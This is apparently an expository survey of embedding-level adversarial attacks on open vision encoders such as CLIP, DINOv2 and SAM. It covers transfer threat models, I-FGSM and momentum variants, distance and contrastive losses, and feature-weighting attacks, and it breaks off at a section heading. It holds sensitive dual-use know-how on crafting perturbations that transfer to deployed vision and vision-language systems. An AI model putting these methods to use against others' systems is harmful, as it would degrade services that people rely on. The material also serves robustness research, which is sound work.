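# Adversarial attacks that push clean and perturbed embeddings apart, and why they overfit the surrogate model

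## What an embedding-level attack is

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the network produce a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker looks for the change that most increases the classifier's error on the correct label. Many vision systems contain an encoder, a network that turns an image or video into one or more vectors (embeddings, or features) that the rest of the system uses. An embedding-level attack changes the input so that its embedding is far from the embedding of the original, which can be done without a label. The system then uses the wrong embedding for whatever task it performs, such as naming objects, writing captions or answering questions.

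The method has become practical because laboratories publish large encoders, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and other developers build them into their own systems. An attacker can compute a perturbation on the public encoder (the surrogate) and apply it to a system they have never examined (the victim). If the perturbation also works on the victim, researchers say it transfers. Success rates are often much lower on the victim than on the surrogate, and a common explanation is that the perturbation has overfitted the surrogate.

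### The perturbation and the threat model

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean input $x$, so the victim receives $x+\delta$. These attacks usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most eight levels, about 3 per cent of the range. Studies use such different budgets that their success rates are not comparable. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tested image encoders at 2/255, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 8/255 on video encoders. The usual budget for image classifiers is 16/255, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adopted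 for a benchmark drawn from more than a hundred transfer attacks.

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients through it. Black-box attackers lack this access, so some send the model many trial inputs and adjust the perturbation based on its scores or decisions. This can take thousands of queries and is easy to notice. Transfer attackers instead finish the perturbation before sending the model anything.

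Older transfer studies typically gave the attacker a surrogate trained for the same classification task on the same data as the victim. Attacks on open encoders assume the attacker knows less. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the public SAM weights and the input to be altered, but knows neither the victim's task nor its training data. The victims were models that other researchers had adapted from SAM. Most attacks on open encoders are untargeted, which means any wrong output counts as a success.

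### Computing the perturbation

The standard procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). It keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows as the attack improves.

1. Start from $\delta_0 = 0$, or from a little random noise.
2. Run $x+\delta_t$ through the surrogate and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would raise the loss.
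4. Keep only the sign of each component and move every pixel value by the same step $\alpha$ in that direction.
5. Clip the result so that no pixel value has moved by more than $\epsilon$, and return to step 2 until $T$ steps are complete.

In one line,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t}\mathcal{L})\}.$$

With a single step of size $\epsilon$, this attack is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Lu and colleagues took four steps of 2/255 for action detection, so a pixel reached the full budget of 8/255 only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. They took twenty steps of 1/255 for their other tasks, so a pixel could reach the full budget even if its gradient sometimes changed sign.

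*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same loop with clipping and a random starting point. A random start matters more for an embedding attack than for a label attack. At $\delta = 0$, the distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in. Naseer, Khan and colleagues added random noise at the first iteration for this reason in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018).

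Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed step 4. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

Gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, and the division puts them on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much past gradients count. At 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at 1, which transferred best in Dong and colleagues' tests, all past gradients count equally. With past gradients included, a pixel whose gradient changes sign for one step tends to keep moving in the same direction. Dong and colleagues argued that this steadier movement carries the perturbation past local maxima specific to one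 model. They also suggested that it may simply produce a larger overall perturbation within the same per-pixel limit.

### Two objectives for one image

Suppose the image shows a dog, and the victim is a classifier made of an encoder $f$ and a head $g$, a smaller network that turns the embedding into class probabilities. A label attack sets $\mathcal{L}$ to the cross-entropy, $-\log p_{\text{dog}}(x+\delta)$, and raises it until "dog" is no longer the most probable class. An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the classifier's own prediction instead. Either way, the attacker needs both the head and the encoder, because the gradient runs back through both.

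An embedding attack runs the same loop with a different loss. The attacker passes the clean image through the encoder once, stores the embedding $z = f(x)$ to use in place of the label, and then maximises a distance between $z$ and $f(x+\delta)$, such as the sum of absolute differences $\|f(x+\delta)-z\|_1$. Contrastive losses are more elaborate and also compare each embedding with others in the batch. Because the attack doesn't use the head, it can also take little compute. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked the vision-language model PaliGemma through its image encoder alone, without running the much larger language model behind it.

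Pulfer and colleagues also compared the two objectives directly. They took a small DINOv2 encoder, trained one head for classification and another for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), and kept overall image distortion equal across attacks. DINOv2 produces an embedding for each patch of the image, called a patch token, and one class token for the whole image, so an embedding attack can target either.

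| What the attacker optimised | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class-token embedding | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch-token embeddings | 0.1 | 11.6 |

Moving the patch tokens harmed each task almost as much as the attack built for that task. But the contrast is less clear than the general argument suggests, because the classification loss harmed segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did. An attack built for one task can therefore also have broad effects beyond that task, and the choice of embedding mattered as much as the choice to attack without labels.

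When the attacker has the victim's encoder, attacks on classification succeed almost as often without the label as with it. Silva and colleagues attacked a vision transformer at 2/255 and reached 97.9 per cent success with an embedding loss, compared with 99.9 per cent with label-based FGSM and PGD.

*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) provides some evidence on why a label attack can fail to disrupt other tasks. The researchers reconstructed images from the internal features of attacked inputs. After a label-based PGD attack, the reconstruction still closely resembled the original picture, although the predicted class had changed. They also measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the final layer. In ResNet-152, three label attacks produced distances of 0.37 to 0.60, compared with 0.81 for their own feature attack. In Inception-v3, the gap was much smaller,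 with 0.41 to 0.51 for the label attacks and 0.55 for the feature attack.

Embedding distance is a good proxy for harm across many heads because most large displacements affect most of them. However, a large displacement does not guarantee a wrong answer. If a head multiplies the embedding by a matrix $W$, any displacement that $W$ maps to zero leaves the head's output unchanged.

### From feature adversaries to open encoders

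The idea is about a decade old. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a source image, within 10/255 per pixel, until its internal features resembled those of an unrelated guide image. Although they never optimised for a label, the network assigned the guide's class in 95 of 100 trial pairs. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised the target to any feature vector the attacker chooses. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, used no target and trained a single perturbation for all images by increasing a network's activations. Naseer and colleagues returned to one perturbation per image and maximised the distance from the clean features at one layer of the classifier VGG-16, while Ganeshan and colleagues disrupted every layer. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) linked the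 choice of layer to transfer, reporting evidence that perturbations of features at the classification layer are "overly model-specific". Xia and colleagues then applied the approach to SAM, Pulfer and colleagues and Silva and colleagues to general image encoders, and Lu and colleagues to video. The surrogate in the early work usually stood in for some other network, whereas an open encoder used as the surrogate may be a component of the victim.

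### What the surrogate and the victim share

Developers reuse an open encoder in two main ways. They may freeze its weights $\phi$ and train only a new head $g$ on its output, so that the system computes $g(f_\phi(x))$. Or they may fine-tune the encoder, training it further on their own data, which changes its weights to $\phi + \Delta\phi$. Both approaches are used in temporal action detection, the task of finding which actions occur in a long video and when. ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet use features from a frozen encoder, which was the public VideoMAE in Lu and colleagues' experiments, whereas AdaTAD fine-tunes VideoMAE. Developers who adapt SAM typically fine-tune its image encoder and train the remaining parts from scratch. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices beside them.

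If the victim contains the surrogate unchanged, the attacker can compute exactly how much a perturbation changes the victim's embedding. The attack is white-box for the encoder, and only the head is unknown. If the victim contains a fine-tuned copy, the attacker's gradients are approximations, and their accuracy depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. If the victim's encoder was trained independently, it shares no weights with the surrogate, and its embeddings may have a different number of dimensions. A perturbation then transfers only if the two networks are sensitive to similar changes in the pixels.

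Papers often report all of these as "transfer" or "black-box" results, although an attack's success can depend on which one is tested. When Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2, classification accuracy under attack was 0.2 per cent with the frozen encoder, 10.4 per cent after LoRA and 92.4 per cent after full fine-tuning. They found that perturbations rarely transferred between independently trained encoders, and with no clear pattern, though transfer was more likely between models of different sizes from the same family. Averages can also hide the distinction. Lu and colleagues' headline figure for action detection is a mean over four detectors, three of which contain the surrogate unchanged.

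### Surrogate overfitting

A perturbation overfits its surrogate when further optimisation increases its effect on the surrogate but increases its effect on victim models much less or not at all. Dong and colleagues described this pattern for label attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one step of FGSM fooled it on 72.3 per cent of images and fooled the related Inception-v4 on 28.2 per cent. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but Inception-v4 on only 22.8 per cent.

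Making a perturbation has been compared to training a model. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to generalisation. The comparison explains why attacking several surrogates at once helps, as a larger training set would. It is imperfect because ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and this does not hold for a surrogate and a victim that different teams designed for different purposes. Using a single surrogate is also an extreme case, equivalent to training on one example.

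An attack that works better on the surrogate than on the victim has not necessarily overfit, since the victim may simply be harder to fool. Evidence of overfitting has to come from how the attack's success on the victim changes as optimisation continues. Early feature attacks looked promising on this test. Naseer and colleagues found that their attack on VGG-16 features kept getting stronger against Inception-v3 over as many as 100 iterations, and concluded that it did not overfit. Attacking a victim that reuses the surrogate's frozen encoder cannot show whether the attack overfits, because both models use the same encoder.

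### How studies score an attack

Attack success rate has at least three definitions in this literature. Wang and colleagues count the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Lu and colleagues count the share of previously correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Ganeshan and colleagues use a "fooling rate", the share of images whose predicted label changes, even from one wrong label to another. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before an attack and 30 afterwards, with no wrong answer becoming right. The success rate is 70 per cent by Wang's definition, though it would have been 40 per cent with no attack, and 50 per cent by Lu's. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on images that their models already classified correctly.

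Detection tasks need a different measure because a detector must locate something in space or time as well as classify it. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true interval reaches a set threshold. IoU is the overlap between the two intervals divided by the total span they cover. If an action runs from second 10 to second 20 and the detector reports 12 to 22, the overlap is 8 seconds and the total span is 12, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection is correct at a threshold of 0.6 but wrong at 0.7. For one class, average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector lowers its confidence requirement and finds more of the true actions. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes. Lu and colleagues also average mAP over IoU thresholds, from 0.3 to 0.7 on the video dataset THUMOS14 and from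 0.1 to 0.9 on another, Charades.

A stronger attack gives a lower mAP but a higher attack success rate, and the mAP after an attack means little without the clean score. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the same I-FGSM attack reduced ActionFormer's mAP from 50.40 to 7.59 per cent on THUMOS14 and from 30.36 to 4.64 per cent on Charades. The drops were about 43 and 26 points, but each was about 85 per cent of the clean score.

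## Distance losses and the direction in which they push

An attacker who has only an encoder must choose how to measure the distance between the clean embedding $z = f(x)$ and the embedding of the altered input, $z' = f(x+\delta)$. The usual choices are L1, squared L2 (Euclidean) and cosine distance. The choice affects the direction in which the embedding moves, and therefore how much the attack harms a particular victim.

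### Three distances and their gradients

Let $d = z' - z$ be the embedding's displacement, and let $J$ be the encoder's Jacobian at the current input. The entries of $J$ are the rates at which each embedding coordinate changes with each pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of any of these losses with respect to $\delta$ is $J^\top$ times a vector that depends on the loss. In the table, $\hat z$ and $\hat z'$ are $z$ and $z'$ scaled to length 1, and $c = \hat z \cdot \hat z'$ is their cosine similarity.

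| Objective to maximise | Gradient with respect to $\delta$ | Value at $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1: $\lVert d \rVert_1$ | $J^\top \mathrm{sign}(d)$ | undefined; software returns 0 |
| Squared L2: $\lVert d \rVert_2^2$ | $2J^\top d$ | 0 |
| Cosine: $1 - c$ | $-J^\top(\hat z - c\,\hat z')/\lVert z' \rVert_2$ | 0 |

With squared L2, each embedding coordinate influences the next step in proportion to how far it has already moved. With L1, every coordinate that has moved has equal influence. Among displacements of the same Euclidean length, the L1 distance is greatest when all coordinates move equally, so an attacker who maximises it favours spread-out changes over sparse ones. Lu and colleagues, who use the L1 loss on video embeddings, describe it as promoting sparse deviations, but that is the effect of minimising an L1 norm.

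The cosine distance depends on the direction of $z'$, not its length. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the two embeddings point in opposite directions. If the encoder scales its outputs to length 1, then $\lVert d \rVert_2^2 = 2(1-c)$, and the squared L2 and cosine attacks are the same.

Some attacks use the L2 distance without squaring it. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives its gradient, which is $J^\top d/\lVert d \rVert_2$ in the notation above. This gradient points in the same direction as that of the squared distance, and I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so both distances produce identical updates once the embedding has moved.

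### Why the attack needs a random start

None of these distances gives a usable gradient at $\delta = 0$, where the two embeddings coincide. The squared L2 gradient is zero because $d = 0$, and the cosine gradient is zero because $c = 1$ and $\hat z = \hat z'$. The L1 distance has a kink there, where standard software sets the derivative to zero, and the unsquared L2 gradient becomes $0/0$. When the gradient is zero, I-FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged at every step. Momentum doesn't help, because MI-FGSM divides the gradient by its norm, which is also zero.

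The random noise that Naseer and colleagues added avoids this problem, which researchers in semi-supervised learning had already met. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) trains a classifier to give similar predictions for an input and its worst small perturbation. The divergence between the two predictions has zero slope at zero perturbation, so the method uses the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Under an L2 budget, the perturbation that maximises this term lies along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) applies the same argument to the cosine distance between speech embeddings.

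The random start also affects the result. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that there are always two best perturbations in the second-order approximation, because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ produce the same distance. Its method computes the true divergence for both and keeps the perturbation with the larger value. In an embedding attack, the initial noise usually determines which one the attack follows. This can greatly change the effect on the victim model, because if a displacement lowers a classifier's score for "dog", the opposite displacement raises it.

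### The attack follows the top singular direction

For a small perturbation the encoder is roughly linear, so $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$, with $J$ now taken at the clean input. The squared L2 loss becomes $\lVert J\delta \rVert_2^2$. The singular value decomposition splits $J$ into separate channels,

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

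Each $v_i$ is a pattern of pixel changes, $u_i$ is the direction in which the embedding moves in response, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so

$$\lVert J\delta \rVert_2^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot \delta)^2, \qquad \sum_i (v_i \cdot \delta)^2 \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \le \epsilon^2.$$

The sum is largest when the whole budget goes to the pattern with the highest gain. The best perturbation is therefore $\pm\epsilon v_1$, which moves the embedding by $\epsilon\sigma_1$ along $u_1$.

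Gradient ascent converges to this answer. The gradient $2J^\top J\delta$ multiplies the part of $\delta$ along each $v_i$ by $2\sigma_i^2$. If the attacker replaces $\delta$ with the gradient, rescaled to the budget, the part along $v_1$ grows relative to the part along $v_2$ by a factor of $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2$ at every step. This procedure is power iteration, and it works from almost any random start because almost all of them have a component along $v_1$.

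Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that the correspondence is exact under two conditions. The network must be linear over the whole perturbation budget, as ReLU networks can be because they are piecewise linear, and the step must be large enough that only the current gradient matters. Their theorem concerns a classifier's final scores, but the argument needs only a piecewise linear output, so it also covers the embeddings of such networks. They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed the full singular value decomposition at 200 test images. Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and progressively less with the lower ones.

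Ordinary networks are not linear over a realistic perturbation budget. Roth and colleagues found that the largest singular value of a normally trained network grew as the input moved away from the clean image, while that of adversarially trained networks stayed much flatter. Vision transformers have no exactly linear regions. The singular direction at the clean image is therefore a good guide to the first steps of an attack on an open encoder, but a rougher guide to the later steps, which follow the Jacobian at the point the attack has reached.

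The number of steps the attack needs is less settled. *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports that one power iteration was enough for good results in training, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses one iteration, on radio signals. Roth and colleagues argue that one iteration generally approximates the dominant direction too poorly to protect a network against iterative attacks. Both can be true because a training method can benefit from any direction of high sensitivity, whereas an iterative attacker will go on to find a more damaging one.

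The cosine distance needs one change. For small perturbations,

$$1 - c \approx \frac{\lVert PJ\delta \rVert_2^2}{2\lVert z \rVert_2^2},$$

where $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $z$. The attack follows the top singular direction of $PJ$ and spends nothing on making the embedding longer or shorter.

A per-pixel budget makes the problem harder. In the linear approximation, the largest distance occurs at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has moved by the full $\epsilon$ up or down. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and so $2^{150{,}528}$ corners. Roth and colleagues note that finding the best corner is NP-hard for both the L1 and the L2 distance, so no efficient general method is known. Sign-gradient steps find a good corner, and different random starts can lead to different ones.

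### A large displacement that does no harm

Suppose an input has two pixels, the embedding has two coordinates, and $J = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$. The attacker has an L2 budget of 1, and the task head outputs only the second coordinate of the embedding. The top singular direction is the first pixel, so the squared L2 attack produces $\delta = (1, 0)$, which moves the embedding by 3 and the output by 0. The perturbation $\delta = (0, 1)$ moves the embedding by only 1 but changes the output by 1.

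The harm disappears as the attack's loss improves. The starting perturbation $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves the embedding by 1.97 and the output by 0.80. After one power iteration, the embedding moves by 2.97 and the output by 0.15, and after two, by 3.00 and 0.02. An attacker who watched only the loss would think the attack was getting stronger. The attack fails because embedding distance is the wrong measure of harm for this head. The surrogate here is the victim's own encoder, so a difference between the two models cannot be the cause.

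The choice of distance changes the outcome, as the same example shows. The cosine attack depends on the direction of the clean embedding, so the table gives two cases for it.

| Objective | Chosen perturbation | Embedding moves by | Output moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 0 |
| L1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 2.86 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, clean embedding (10, 0) | (−0.30, 0.95) | 1.31 | 0.95 |
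| Cosine, clean embedding (0, 10) | (0.99, −0.10) | 2.99 | 0.10 |
| The head's own output | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

L1 does some harm because it gives the second coordinate some weight. Cosine does almost the maximum harm when the clean embedding lies along the coordinate the head ignores, and very little when it lies along the one the head uses. None of the three losses is reliably best, because the attacker doesn't know which coordinate the head uses.

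The example depends on the two pixels competing for a shared L2 budget. Under a per-pixel budget of 1, an attacker facing $J = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ could move both pixels fully and change the output by 1. The problem returns when both coordinates depend on the same pixels. With

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

raising both pixels moves the embedding by 6 and the output by 0, while raising one and lowering the other moves both by 2. Squared L2 prefers the harmless perturbation. Sign steps usually find it too, but a start close to $(1, -1)$ leads to the corner with the smaller displacement, which is the one that harms the task.

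For any linear head $W$, the output changes by $WJ\delta$, so the most harmful direction is the top singular direction of $WJ$. The attacker knows $J$ but has to guess $W$. Real heads discard much of the embedding. For example, the scores of a ten-class linear classifier on a 768-dimensional embedding are unaffected by displacements in at least 758 independent directions. Even a displacement that changes the scores may leave the correct class on top or increase its lead.

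A small displacement, by contrast, limits the harm. If a head's output can change by at most $K$ times the distance its input moves, moving the embedding by $r$ changes the output by at most $Kr$. Suppose an image retrieval system labels an image by its nearest reference embedding, with the right reference at distance $a$ and the closest wrong one at distance $b$. By the triangle inequality, no displacement shorter than $(b-a)/2$ can change the label. An attack through the encoder must therefore move the embedding, but moving it is not sufficient. Retrieval also favours the attacker, because the system uses distances between whole embeddings. When Panum and colleagues attacked retrieval models of this kind with PGD, the accuracy of normally trained models fell from at least 59.1 per cent to at most 4.0 per cent.

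*VEAttack* (2025) raises the same concern about large vision-language models, which pass image features through an alignment layer to a language model. An L2 loss may concentrate the perturbation on a few feature dimensions, which has little effect if the alignment layer is insensitive to them. *VEAttack* uses cosine similarity instead. The table suggests that this is a reasonable choice, but cosine similarity cannot guarantee harm when the alignment layer is unknown.

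### How earlier attacks chose layers and weights

This problem arose in attacks on classifiers' internal features before researchers turned to open encoders. Unlike an attacker with only an encoder, the designers of those attacks had a complete classifier, which they could use to identify which feature changes mattered.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided choosing a layer by using all of them. Their attack, TAP, maximises

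$$\ell(x+\delta, t) + \lambda \sum_{k} \lVert T(f_k(x)) - T(f_k(x+\delta)) \rVert_2 + \eta \sum_i |R_i(\delta)|,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy on label $t$, $f_k$ is the output of layer $k$, and $T$ takes the square root of each activation's size, keeping its sign, so that a few large activations don't dominate. $R_i(\delta)$ is the average of the perturbation over a three-by-three neighbourhood, and the last term favours smooth patterns, because convolutional layers tend to average out fine-grained noise. The feature term had a practical purpose: in a deep classifier the gradient of the cross-entropy can almost vanish before it reaches the pixels, and distances at intermediate layers supply a stronger one.

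TAP starts from the clean image without noise, which works because the cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient there. The first step therefore comes from the label term, and the distances take effect afterwards. Zhou and colleagues justified the feature term by arguing that a large distance in the intermediate layers will, with high probability, produce a large distance in the output. The two-pixel example shows that this is an empirical claim about trained networks and does not follow from the mathematics.

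Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used one layer and a known direction. Their method, ILA, begins with an adversarial example $x'$ that an ordinary attack has already produced. The displacement it causes at layer $k$, $d' = f_k(x') - f_k(x)$, serves as a guide, and ILA looks for a new perturbation that maximises the dot product

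$$\big(f_k(x+\delta) - f_k(x)\big) \cdot d'.$$

This objective is linear in the displacement. Its gradient at $\delta = 0$ is $J_k^\top d'$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$. This is generally not zero, so ILA can also start from the clean image. The sign is also unambiguous, because moving against the guide lowers the objective. In the two-pixel example, a guide of $(0, 1)$ would lead directly to the harmful perturbation. However, ILA needs to be given a guide, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments it came from attacks on a classifier's decision.

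Huang and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation at the pixel limit cannot grow in the image but can still produce a larger change in the features. They also tried a looser objective that scores length and direction separately. Its best setting lowered the victim models' accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the best balance between length and direction differed from model to model.

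To choose the layer without using any victim model, they ran ILA at each layer in turn and measured how much larger the resulting displacement was than the guide's at every layer of the surrogate. They then picked the latest layer at which this ratio still peaked. They argue that at later layers the guide's direction agrees better with a direction that fools many models, but that in the last few layers the objective fits the surrogate's own decision boundary too closely. The claim about the last few layers is supported by a test on ResNet-18, in which late-layer attacks deteriorated faster when they added three linear layers to the end of the network than when they added the same layers with nonlinear activations. The evidence for the claim about direction is less independent, because they estimated the shared direction from the same four models on which they tested the attack.

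Later work showed that transfer depends heavily on the guide. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), guides from 10 steps of I-FGSM consistently produced better transfer than guides from 100 steps, although more steps helped when I-FGSM was used alone. That method replaces the single guide with a linear model that predicts the classification loss from the feature displacement and is fitted over the steps of an ordinary attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that ILA's perturbations drift from the guide, to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.90, and that smaller displacements exactly along the guide did more damage to the victim model. This is direct evidence from trained networks that a displacement's direction can matter more than its size.

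Other researchers weighted the individual features within a layer. Ganeshan and colleagues used activation as a sign of importance: their attack, FDA, suppresses features that are above the average across channels and strengthens those below it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this rule with gradients. Their attack, FIA, minimises

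$$\sum_j w_j\, f_{k,j}(x+\delta),$$

where $w_j$ measures how much feature $j$ supports the correct class. A feature with positive weight goes down and one with negative weight goes up. Taking $w_j$ from the gradient at the original image gives a noisy result with large values away from the object, so FIA averages the gradient over many copies of the image with randomly deleted pixels. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that the object's features survive the deletions, while features peculiar to one network fluctuate and cancel out. They blame plain feature distances, such as Naseer and colleagues' squared error, for treating both kinds alike and so fitting the surrogate.

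Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that a gradient can be small for an important feature. If the classifier's score has already levelled off, a small change in the feature makes no difference, although removing the feature would. Their attack, NAA, follows the score along a straight path from a black image to the real one and credits each feature with

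$$A_j \approx (y_j - y_j') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m),$$

where $y_j$ and $y_j'$ are the feature's values on the real and black images, $F$ is the classifier's output, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are images along the path. Without the approximation, the credits add up to the change in the output between the two images. Computing them exactly would take close to a million gradient operations per step, so Zhang and colleagues assume that two sets of gradients, those before the layer and those after it, are uncorrelated along the path. Both sets vary with the same images, so nothing guarantees this, and the case for the shortcut rests on how well the attack performs.

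FIA and NAA are now mostly baselines. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark lists several successors that change how the weights are computed. FMAA updates FIA's weights as the attack proceeds, RPA masks whole patches instead of single pixels, and DANAA replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one. MFAA combines gradients from several layers, and P2FA perturbs the features directly before converting the result back to pixels. BFA, which had the highest average success of these, computes its weights from partly attacked images and treats supporting and opposing features differently. FIA, NAA and their successors all take their weights from a classifier's output. An attacker who has only CLIP's image encoder, or a video encoder without its head, has no such output to differentiate and must go back to plain distances or find another way to choose a direction.

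### Patch-wise cosine objectives

For CLIP, the way the encoder was trained offers a partial substitute. CLIP learned to match images with captions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so the direction of its final image embedding carries the meaning and the length does not. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, built an attack called Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM) on this fact. It minimises

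$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{p} \frac{f_k^p(x)\cdot f_k^p(x+\delta)}{\lVert f_k^p(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_k^p(x+\delta)\rVert},$$

where $f_k^p$ is the vector for token $p$ at layer $k$. The tokens include every image patch and the class token. For a ViT-B/16 encoder with a 224-by-224 image, that means 197 tokens at each of 12 layers, or 2,364 separate cosine similarities. In convolutional encoders, which have no tokens, Hu and colleagues treat the vector of channel values at each position as the patch's embedding.

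Comparing patches one at a time spreads the damage across the image. A squared L2 distance over the whole feature map can keep growing just because a few patches move very far. Under PRM, each patch contributes a number between −1 and 1, so once a patch points the opposite way, the attack gains nothing more from it and the remaining gradient comes from other patches. This suits an attacker who doesn't know the task, because a segmentation model needs all the patches, while a question-answering model may need only the few that show the object being asked about.

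*VEAttack* gives another reason for attacking patches. Large vision-language models usually use CLIP's patch tokens and ignore its class token, so an attack on the class token affects them only indirectly. *VEAttack* therefore minimises cosine similarity on the patch tokens alone.

The argument from CLIP's training is strongest for the final class token, the only image vector that CLIP compared with text. For patch tokens and earlier layers, Hu and colleagues rely on other studies in which fine-tuning or changes to the architecture brought out a similar alignment with language. The objective is also still a distance from the clean embedding. It weights every token equally, whether or not the victim model uses it, and it has no preferred direction away from the clean vector, so all rotations by the same angle score equally well.

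## Contrastive losses and their unequal gradients

A contrastive loss pushes each perturbed embedding away from its own clean embedding and towards the clean embeddings of other inputs in the batch. Unlike a distance loss, it therefore gives the attack a preferred direction, and it does so without a classifier. Lu and colleagues based the Transferable Video Attack (TVA), their attack on video encoders, on a contrastive loss and gave a theorem about the loss's gradients to explain why the attack should transfer. The theorem leaves out part of one gradient, and restoring that part changes the explanation.

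### InfoNCE in training

InfoNCE comes from self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns from unlabelled data. The developer makes two views of each input, such as two random crops of a photograph, and trains the encoder to recognise which views belong together. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines the loss for one anchor embedding $u$, its partner $v_0$ and $K$ negatives $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which are embeddings of other inputs drawn independently:

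$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_0, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s(u,v_k)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau} + e^{s(u,v_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{s(u,v_K)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is a similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the partner's share. If all the candidates are equally similar to the anchor, the loss is $\log(K+1)$. It approaches 0 as the partner's share approaches 1, and it exceeds $\log(K+1)$ when the partner's share is below $1/(K+1)$, the probability of picking the partner at random.

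The original loss used the plain dot product as its similarity measure. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, trace how later researchers added the temperature and scaled the embeddings to length 1, which makes the dot product a cosine similarity. Most current work uses the scaled version.

### From training loss to attack

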